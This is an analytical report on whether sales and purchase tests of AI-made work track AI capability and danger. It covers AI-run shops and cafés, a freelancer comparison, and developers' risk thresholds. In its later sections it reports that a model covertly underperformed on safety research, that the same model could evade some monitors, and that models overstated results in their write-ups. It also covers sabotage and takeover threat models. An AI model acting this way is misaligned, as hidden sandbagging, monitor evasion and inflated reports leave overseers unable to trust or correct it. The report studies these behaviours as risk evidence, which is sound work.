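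*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a protocol for companies that has many of the right features. People who do that kind of work judge it without knowing who made it. At least two of them grade each task, and a third settles disagreements. A measure counts towards a decision only if the corrected agreement is at least 0.6; otherwise the company must revise the rubric. GDPval's illustrative 0.39 would fail. A fixed minimum makes sense for checking invoices, but for design or writing it could encourage companies to remove the questions where taste matters.

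*EnterpriseVal* also gives a way to correct an automated judge when people can grade only some of the work. The AI judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and the method subtracts the average difference on that sample from the AI's score. Suppose an AI judge passes 17.9% of 240 projects. In a sample of 60, it passes 11, and people pass four of those 11 and none of the others. The difference is seven out of 60, or 11.7 points, which lowers the estimate to 6.2%.

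This removes the bias on average, but an automated judge can still be so inaccurate that ignoring it gives a more precise answer. In the example, the correction has a standard error of about 4.1 points, while using only the human verdicts on the 60 projects would give 6.7%, with a standard error of about 3.2 points.

A protocol should also state who the judges were, whether they had ever bought this kind of work, how long they spent judging, and how many guessed which version was the AI's. It should include some deliverables with planted errors, such as a wrong tax rate in a tidy spreadsheet, to measure how often judges miss faults that would cost a client money.

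Judges should also evaluate a second professional's work under the same conditions. On *EuroExec*, human experts met the standard for a solved question more than 90% of the time, and the best models did so about half the time, so the standard was achievable. The Remote Labor Index has no such comparison. If evaluators would accept a second freelancer's version only 60% of the time, because they always compare it with work the first freelancer chose to submit, then an AI that scored 60% would already be as good as a hired professional.

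## Evidence from actual sales and hiring

A few companies have let AI agents trade with real customers, who, unlike benchmark judges, spend their own money. Most of these businesses have lost money, but the results are hard to interpret because sales depend on more than the quality of the work.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office run by its Claude model. Anthropic set up the shop with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real tools and money. The first agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

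By December 2025, newer models with better tools had largely eliminated the shop's loss-making weeks. The shop sold snacks, drinks and custom merchandise, and had expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research an item's price and delivery time before giving a quote. This made its quotes higher and its delivery estimates longer but more realistic.

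Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. In one message, it said the shop was $12,287.25 short of a $15,000 revenue target, but based on the sales figure in the same message, the shortfall was $12,350.80.

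People stocked the shelves, delivered the goods and approved every purchase from suppliers. They also had to step in when the agents made bad decisions. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. The shopkeeper also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

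Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's profits account for these people's time or the cost of running the models. The profits also depended on the customers, who were all colleagues and had begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the agent, they manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

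### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. One, Andon Market, is a San Francisco gift shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Its stock included paperbacks, wooden games, soap dispensers and a few snacks. According to a September SFGate report quoted by Slashdot, the store's funds had fallen from $100,000 to $60,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

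Two human employees did the physical work at first. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. He also said Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. But he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

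In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), someone first had to remind the agent of a policy it had written and then forgotten.

An AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm, while human baristas make and serve the coffee. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained food and outdoor seating permits, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

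Mona was much worse at ordering stock. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. On some days it missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs thinks the agent forgets earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

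PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in more than $4,000 in its first 14 days. According to Brooks, sales had passed $5,700 by 11 May, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs, so the early loss is weak evidence of how well Mona managed the café.

The November results are harder to excuse. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, leaving nothing for wages, rent or ingredients. Nine customers spending $8 each would bring in $72 a day, about a third of the café's daily average in its first few weeks.

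### What the customers were paying for

A customer told Brooks that her drink was good, but a human barista had made it. The AI manages the café, and the café's owner is the one who pays for management. The purchase test should therefore be whether an owner would pay a human manager who got the same results. The café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and many owners would have looked for another manager.

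However, a human manager might also have failed. New cafés often lose money, Stockholm has plenty of competitors, and nobody ran a similar café with the same budget under a human manager. Andon Labs could test this by having a human manager take over for three months, or by opening several pairs of cafés. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes Andon Café as a favourite among attempts to test AI on messier work and predicts more tests of this kind, perhaps as repeated case studies. Repetition would help show how much of a result is due to location or luck.

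Early sales also benefited from novelty. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to rename a pastry after itself for three months. Together they made up almost a third of the first $4,000. Negotiating these deals took a skill that benchmarks with a fixed brief don't test, but a start-up would probably be less interested in naming a pastry at an ordinary new café. Luna acknowledged the problem in *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the San Francisco store opened, writing that "the novelty brings people in once."

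Press coverage also brings in customers, and it gives Andon Labs a reason to keep an unprofitable shop open. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except marketing, and admits that his article adds to the publicity. In September, Andon Labs began offering outside users a platform for running companies with AI agents. A shop that loses $40,000 might be worth keeping open as advertising for that platform, so its survival isn't evidence that the AI manages it well.

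The experiment may also have put some customers off. The SFGate reporter wanted a can of Olipop soda, but the clerk wasn't allowed to sell it to him, so he had to order from Luna by phone. Luna told him the store didn't sell lollipops. A shop whose clerk could take payment would probably lose fewer sales.

The price can make sales misleading as well. Anthropic's first shopkeeper agent easily sold tungsten cubes to employees who wanted them cheap, but it lost money on them because it was bad at setting prices. Sales figures are therefore much more useful alongside the full cost of what was sold, including the cost of running the model and paying the people who helped.

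### Products made mostly by AI

Anthropic's shop also sold products that an AI had helped design. A third agent put images on T-shirts, hats and other goods to customers' specifications, then ordered them. Many of these products made a decent profit, and the most popular custom item was a stress ball with Anthropic's name on it. But a manufacturer made the ball, the customers worked for Anthropic, and choosing where to put a logo is a small part of product design.

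Games, books and music would be a better test, because the buyer pays for the content itself. Ajeya Cotra considered one example, AI-made visual novels. But even reliable sales figures for the bestsellers would leave out the failures. Suppose 2,000 people publish games made mostly by AI, and 20 of those games sell more than 500 copies. News stories and sales charts will feature the 20. Someone who sees only those games can't tell whether the success rate was 1% or 50%. Games that their makers abandoned won't appear in any count.

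The same problem affects games by human developers, many of which also sell badly. A fair comparison would include every game that a group of developers started in a given month, whether or not they used AI, and follow them for a year. It would count abandoned games as failures and record how much each developer spent on advertising.

Researchers would also need to know how much of the work people did. A seller who spent 200 hours rewriting a game's dialogue can still advertise the game as AI-made, and has little reason to mention the rewriting. Another seller may hide the AI's role because an "AI-made" label puts some players off. Researchers would need the original prompts, the number of discarded versions and the hours of editing to separate the AI's contribution from the person's.

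Sales where the buyer isn't told that AI made the product would in one way be the best evidence, because the buyer pays real money and believes a human made it. Buyers then don't have to imagine the situation described by the clause "if humans had made it". But researchers can't easily find these products, and they can't honestly run an experiment that deceives paying customers in this way without telling them afterwards and offering refunds.

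### Paying freelancers to do the same jobs

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) compares an AI agent with freelancers the researchers hired and paid through Upwork. Toloka had an interest in the result because it was evaluating its own product, a service called Tendem in which an AI does the routine work and a human expert helps and checks.

Toloka paid practitioners to write 94 tasks like those clients often post on freelance sites, such as collecting business contacts, researching a market or building a dashboard. ChatGPT agent, Tendem and a freelancer each did every task. A reviewer who didn't know who had done the work rated it good (ready for a client), mediocre (needing some edits) or bad (unusable without substantial rework).

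| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Mediocre | 16.0% | 25.5% | 19.1% |
| Bad | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Declined the task | 1.1% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48.00 | Subscription |
| Median total time | 16.4 hours | 35.0 hours | About 6 minutes |

On Toloka's tasks, ChatGPT agent produced client-ready work about three-quarters as often as the freelancers did, and with only 94 tasks that gap could be due to chance. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators accepted 1.3% of its work. The results probably differ mainly because Toloka's tasks were small office jobs, while the index consists mostly of larger design and multimedia projects. Toloka's reviewers also rated each piece of work on its own, whereas the index's evaluators required it to match a sample that a freelancer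 had chosen to submit.

Only 53% of the freelancers' work was ready for a client, so an AI that reached that score on these tasks would match the people a client could hire cheaply. Toloka preferred the least expensive applicants with a job success rate above 80%, along with promising newcomers, so more expensive freelancers might have done better. It also didn't tell the freelancers whether they could use AI, and some may have used it, although the paper calls this group "human-only".

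Tendem's median price, which Toloka emphasises, was 36% lower than the freelancers', but its average price was 44% higher, and the average determines what a client pays for all 94 tasks. Dividing the average price by the share of good results gives about $93 per good result for Tendem and $90 for the freelancers. Tendem's figure covers only labour and AI costs, so a client would presumably pay more once Toloka added its profit. Tendem's main advantages in this trial are therefore speed and more consistent quality.

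Only one reviewer rated each task, although others spot-checked many of the ratings. The reviewers came from Toloka's professional network. A trial would be more convincing if an independent group chose the tasks and the reviewers, and if clients paid Tendem's actual price.

### What a sale adds to a judge's verdict

Toloka had to choose each freelancer before seeing the work, as clients usually do, so it relied on applicants' experience, prices and success rates. A new AI agent has no track record, so even if its work is equally good, it may get fewer jobs until it has completed enough to earn clients' trust.

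Tendem also asks for missing details at the start and returns work for revision if a check finds serious problems. These steps can turn a mediocre report into a usable one, so a judge who sees only an AI's first version may underestimate the work the client would finally receive. But if the client has to explain every mistake, the revisions may take more time than the AI saved.

Liability affects whether clients will buy. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer at Andon Café got food poisoning. A company may refuse to let an AI agent order its food until it knows who would be liable, even if the agent orders better than a human manager would. Clients may therefore turn down an AI more because of the contract on offer than its ability, or buy mainly because the contract includes a generous guarantee.

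Clients often get AI work through a subscription, so no sale is recorded for each piece. A shop owner who used to pay a freelancer $50 for product descriptions may now write them with an existing chatbot subscription. The freelance site then records one fewer job, and the AI company records the same monthly payment as before. A fall in job postings and pay for that kind of writing could therefore be good evidence that clients accept AI work, if researchers can rule out other causes, such as smaller marketing budgets.

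### Delegated tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect high benchmark scores to lead people to delegate more work to AI, but they don't think the scores will show that AI can replace workers, because the tasks are so self-contained. Each task in the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents calls for a single response to a single request, without the company policies, processes and strategy that an employee has to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham think other office jobs will probably change in the way coding agents have already changed programming.

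This fits polling by Epoch AI, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. The failures at Andon Café also support the argument. Drafting an order for napkins is easy, but Mona had trouble remembering every earlier order.

But delegation can still reduce the number of workers a company needs. Suppose ten people spend 60% of their time on tasks they can hand to an AI, and checking the results takes a third as long as doing the tasks did. Their remaining tasks take 40% of their old hours and checking takes 20%, so six people could do the same work. All ten keep their jobs only if demand grows by about two-thirds. A benchmark can help estimate the time saved, but not how much more work clients will order.

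Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval is falling short as an early indicator of automation. By February 2026, models had matched human experts on the benchmark, but the economic effects of AI "remain muted". The newsletter attributes this shortcoming to researchers' need for tests they can run quickly and often, which favours clean, well-defined tasks over the messy ones that fill much of a working day.

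That conclusion came very early, only about two months after the release of GPT-5.2, the model that reached parity. An early indicator is supposed to move before the economy does, and companies need time to negotiate contracts, check security, train staff and reorganise work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Exposure Scores* that a technology's effects generally lag well behind its capability, and that a business's decision to adopt it depends on much more than that capability.

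The effects may have been larger, though. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Dominski and Lee that compared US employment around the start of 2023 with employment two years later. For every ten additional points of exposure to AI, an occupation's employment fell by 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. It is hard to believe that AI alone caused this, because the employment changes in two occupations 40 points apart in exposure would differ by 22 to 34 percentage points after only two years. Other changes may have affected the same occupations. The decline also came before any model reached parity on GDPval, so it can't show what happens after AI passes that test.

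Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation, but it could account for almost any gap between a benchmark and the economy. One way to test it is to look at people who already have the best tools and want to use them. If they can hand over most of their work to those tools, slow adoption probably explains much of the gap elsewhere. If they can't, the benchmark probably leaves out something important.

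A writer for Epoch AI's newsletter tested AI on three of their own tasks, counting a result as a success only if it was good enough to use. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt model's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted an article, but after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, the writer would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text of another article into a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

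Slow adoption can't explain these failures. The author used AI heavily and tried to make it work on each task, though for only 30 to 60 minutes. They also chose tasks they expected to be hard for AI, so the results don't show how much of the whole job it could do. They gave AI even odds of succeeding at the website by late 2027, the publishing task by mid-2028 and the article by around the end of 2028. Those forecasts are now ten months old, and today's models are considerably stronger than those tested.

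## Whether sellable work tracks the capabilities that matter for risk

Many people who follow AI progress worry less about AI doing paid work, such as lease reviews, than about AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, attack a power grid or speed up AI research faster than anyone can supervise it. Developers' safety policies address these dangers by setting risk thresholds, which are capability levels at which the policies call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve such policies. They most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and none of the thresholds METR quotes depends on whether anyone would buy what the AI makes.

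### What developers treat as dangerous

For biological weapons, developers mostly look at how much an AI would help people who could not otherwise make one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model is High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. It says it would halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards would be enough.

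Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also separates known weapons from new ones. For new ones, it considers whether a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold at the point where a model's help to people with low to medium resources would increase expected harm "at severe scale".

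OpenAI rates a model High for cyberattacks if it removes existing bottlenecks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026).

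The thresholds for AI research come closest to describing paid work. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Google's higher level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

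### Comparisons with staff and market prices

METR quotes two more policies that mention prices. Microsoft's highest level for autonomy applies to a model that can automate the whole AI research process "at a fraction of human labor costs". One of Meta's scenarios is an AI that breaks into a well-protected company network very quickly, or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta uses a market price in this risk threshold, but only to judge how cheap the attack is.

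Even these thresholds differ from a purchase test. Anthropic defines competitive costs as "within a factor of 5". Suppose a developer's researchers cost $400 million a year and AI agents could do all their work for $1.6 billion. No employer would make that swap to save money, but the agents would meet Anthropic's threshold. The threshold makes sense for a measure of risk, because a developer in a race might pay four times as much to get research it could not hire enough people to do.

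The thresholds for AI research also cover a whole team's work, including deciding what to study. An AI could write every report and program a research manager would pay for, if given a complete brief for each, and still be unable to run the team.

The weapons thresholds also compare what a person can do with the AI and without it, while a purchase test compares the AI's work with a professional's. An AI could give worse advice than any consultant a client would hire and still greatly help a novice who has no consultant. It could therefore cross a weapons threshold before its advice was good enough to sell.

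### Reasons to expect a link

A purchase test could still be a useful warning if dangerous and sellable skills improve together. Epoch AI reports that benchmark scores are highly correlated, even across subjects that seem unrelated, and gives two possible explanations. Models may have an underlying general ability, a little like IQ in humans, or developers may work hard on many subjects at once, for example by buying training data for each.

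If AI has a general ability, a model that gets better at financial reports will probably also get better at planning attacks. If developers instead improve each subject separately, progress on financial reports is weak evidence of progress in subjects they don't train for.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found rapid improvement in every area the institute tests, including areas critical to national security. But any two scores that rise over time will be correlated, even if they rise for unrelated reasons. A better test would be whether the models that improve most at paid work also improve most at dangerous tasks. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison.

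OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a narrower check of whether dangerous skills rise together. It compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on cyberattack and biology tests. Some of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for skills that could help with weapons.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
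| Breaking out of restricted software | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Long attack scenarios, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which coronaviruses enter cells | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Questions about human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Astra's cyberattack scores were more than double Sol's, but three of the four biology scores hardly changed, and Astra did slightly worse than Sol on the questions about human pathogens. This is only one pair of models, but no single economic score could have tracked both changes. OpenAI also gave no GDPval result for Astra, so we can't make even an informal comparison with paid office work.

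Long paid jobs give a more direct reason to expect a link, because they require planning, remembering earlier decisions and recovering from mistakes, as a long cyberattack does. In 2024 ARC Evals, the group now called METR, published an example protocol for testing whether AI could do serious harm on its own. Its tasks range from a few minutes to weeks of human work. One task in the 16-to-64-hour group is to find duplicate transactions in a company's payment data, which a business might well pay for. A task in the next group is to write a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, and use it to take over a network. But ARC Evals warned that human hours are not a great measure of either difficulty for AI or dangerous capability.

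Early proposals for testing whether an AI could survive without human support included earning money. Such an AI would have to earn more than it spent, rent computers and install copies of itself on them. One draft list of tasks included a job from Upwork, worth about $2,000, to build a website that takes bookings and payments, which is very close to a purchase test. An AI would need only one kind of job that it could do cheaply and reliably to support itself, so it might succeed while failing most of the Remote Labor Index.

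Developers have since given this danger less weight. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for self-replication with a checkpoint that leads to more testing, because it no longer thought that reaching the original threshold called for stronger safeguards. OpenAI still studies self-replication but doesn't include it among the main risks it tracks. An AI can also fund itself through fraud, which an ordinary purchase test wouldn't measure.

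A purchase test tracks job loss better than it tracks other harms. OpenAI counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe harm, and workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. If AI cut their total pay by a tenth, they would lose $300 billion a year. Employers and customers would gain some of that money, though, so it isn't all economic damage. OpenAI also limits its tracked risks to harms that are immediate or that nobody can remedy, and governments have time to respond to gradual job loss.

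### Skills that paid work leaves out

Economic-value benchmarks mostly sample ordinary office and freelance work, and legitimate clients don't advertise for help with weapons. ARC Evals acknowledged a similar gap in its own protocol. The protocol would miss an AI whose superhuman skill in one narrow science let people create new weapons, and such an AI might do badly at spreadsheets and advertisements.

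Safety training can also hide dangerous skills. OpenAI trains its public models to refuse many requests about biology, so it runs some risk tests on a "helpful-only" version without those refusals. A purchase test normally uses the public product and would count a refusal as a failure, even though someone who stole the model could try to remove the refusals.

AI's abilities are also very uneven, even within one model. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised it but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Yet on DAYJOB, the benchmark of long healthcare and finance tasks, Astra met every requirement in only about 12% of healthcare attempts and 22% of finance attempts. DAYJOB's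 pass mark is very strict, so clients might accept more of the work than that. Even so, it would be hard to predict Astra's ability to attack a browser from those scores alone.

One possible reason is that a computer can check whether an attack works, so the AI can keep trying until one does. It can't easily check whether a client will like an advertisement. Epoch AI raises the possibility that AI will keep improving with more computation on tasks it can check, long after its progress on other tasks levels off. If so, tests based on taste and presentation could badly understate progress in hacking.

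### When one success is enough

Buyers need reliability, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 15.8% chance of success, the same as Claude Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

1 − (1 − 0.158)^10 ≈ 82%

Real attempts are seldom independent, as the repeated runs on APEX-Agents showed. But a model's average success rate in cyberattacks can still be far below the share of scenarios it solves at least once. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it ten long attack scenarios. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Sol succeeded in 27% and solved six at least once.

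An average can rank models in the wrong order for risk. ARC Evals illustrates its scoring with invented agents. One succeeds on 70% of day-long tasks but on no week-long or month-long tasks, and its overall score is 8.2 hours. Another succeeds on only 40% of day-long tasks but on 20% of month-long ones, and its score is 2.8 hours. Most employers would prefer the agent with the higher score, but only the lower-scoring agent could finish a month-long attack.

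Attackers do not always get ten tries, however. If each failure carries a 20% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out, the chance of success within ten tries falls from 82% to about 47%. Failed attempts on the attacker's own copy of the software carry no such risk, which is one reason the calculation is more worrying for finding flaws than for attacking a live network.

Biological weapons are different again, because an attacker has to get many steps right, so reliability matters to the attacker almost as much as it does to a buyer. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of working, the whole project works only about 35% of the time. Repeating a failed step may take weeks and more materials, and the attacker may not know which step went wrong. Partly for this reason, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker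 to need repeated, tailored help.

### What buyers cannot see

A buyer sees what an AI delivers, but not whether it could have done better or was trying to do something else. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A customer who bought the weaker work would probably conclude that Astra wasn't very good at the job.

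The opposite problem is work that looks good and contains something harmful. A client might pay for a program that passes every test but has a hidden weakness. In this respect, an AI's intentions are like the quality of a credence good, which buyers can't easily judge even after the purchase.

Developers have thresholds for this too. Google's covers models that understand their situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. Anthropic's covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage. To assess such risks, developers have to look beyond the finished product. OpenAI, for example, compared Astra with Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that monitors flagged Astra about half as often for serious misbehaviour. That result is encouraging, but Astra can evade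 some monitors when testers push it to.

### Warnings that come too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in his essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that what matters is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce AI risk can do much less about it. That point could come before AI has much effect on economic growth. For instance, a small group might gain a decisive advantage from AI while most businesses are still negotiating contracts for it.

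The argument applies strongly to sales figures, which depend on how quickly companies adopt AI. It applies less to a hypothetical purchase test, because a judge can assess an AI's work before anyone has bought it. But an outside judge still has to wait for access to the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released Astra on 3 September, so for almost four weeks customers could not buy the model's work.

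Some of the danger may arise during this period. Anthropic thinks the near-term risk of sabotage is greatest inside AI companies, where a model might influence how they train its successors. Developers could run purchase tests on unreleased models, but they would learn little about that risk from a test of freelance work.

### Measuring AI research directly

A purchase test should track automated AI research better than any other danger, because companies already pay people a lot for the same work. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research under human direction.

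This resembles a real purchase, since OpenAI uses its own computing power to run the agents. But the number measures how much work they do, not what the work is worth. Three agents that spend a day on the same dead end count as three workdays. Astra scored 78% at debugging problems from OpenAI's own research, many of which had taken researchers hours or days. That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of its High level.

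Tests by outside researchers have had mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, so a client who bought the reports without rerunning the experiments might have been satisfied with them.

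*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested a narrower skill, choosing which experiments to run, and used a fixed coding agent to carry them out. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert. The two results are compatible, because they involved different models and because an AI may be very good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to invent a new method. A developer that wants to know how close it is to automating research needs both kinds of test, and neither resembles a customer's decision to buy.

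Direct tests also have problems. Epoch AI points out that the most important research happens inside companies that outsiders can't see into, and that realistic experiments need a lot of expensive computing power. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out having reached its then-current threshold for automated research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Google can also use evidence of its own progress to decide whether it has reached its thresholds. FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google listed both of its AI research thresholds as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon.

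Ajeya Cotra defines "parity" in AI research as the point at which taking away the AI systems would slow progress more than taking away all the people. This milestone doesn't require judging individual pieces of work. An earlier milestone, "adequacy", is the point at which AI could make any progress without people. Cotra gives the example of tractors, which greatly increase what farmers produce but would grow nothing by themselves. A company might therefore pay a great deal for AI research agents long before they reached adequacy.

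Parity matches the risk thresholds more closely than a purchase test does, but nobody can measure it directly, because no company will take all its researchers off their work to test it. A developer could run a small version of the test by giving one project to AI agents alone for a month and a similar project to people without AI. This comparison would still not capture the help each project normally gets from the rest of the company.

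### Purchases that do bear on risk

Some sales are good evidence of dangerous skills. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The company has a strong reason to check each report before paying, and an attacker could use the same skill to find flaws to exploit. Bounties also reward people who succeed only occasionally, since the company pays for valid reports and the finder goes unpaid for the rest.

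Suppose an attempt to find a serious flaw costs $500 in computation and works 5% of the time. Each success then costs $10,000 on average, so a $20,000 bounty makes the search profitable. A criminal with the same model could find a flaw for the same $10,000. Irregular estimated that Astra's cost per success was about a third of Sol's, which in this example would reduce the cost to roughly $3,300. Such a drop would be a useful warning even if the number of bounties stayed the same.

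Bounty income would still be an imperfect measure, because it depends on how many flaws remain and because reporting a flaw is easier than producing a complete attack. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, although OpenAI's own experts reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and an operating system.

Security audits are weaker evidence, because the client often can't tell what the auditor missed. A clean report may come from an AI that checked everything or from one that can't find flaws. Clients could test an auditor by planting a few flaws in the software before the audit and paying according to how many the auditor finds.

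Some legitimate paid work in biology also uses skills close to dangerous ones. In OpenAI's test from Dyno Therapeutics, models predict which shells will assemble for a type of virus that scientists adapt to carry genes into cells. A company developing treatments might pay for accurate predictions, and OpenAI uses the same predictions as a partial stand-in for dangerous design skills. Astra scored 0.528, well above a simple baseline's 0.288 but below the 0.600 that OpenAI provisionally treats as a warning sign.
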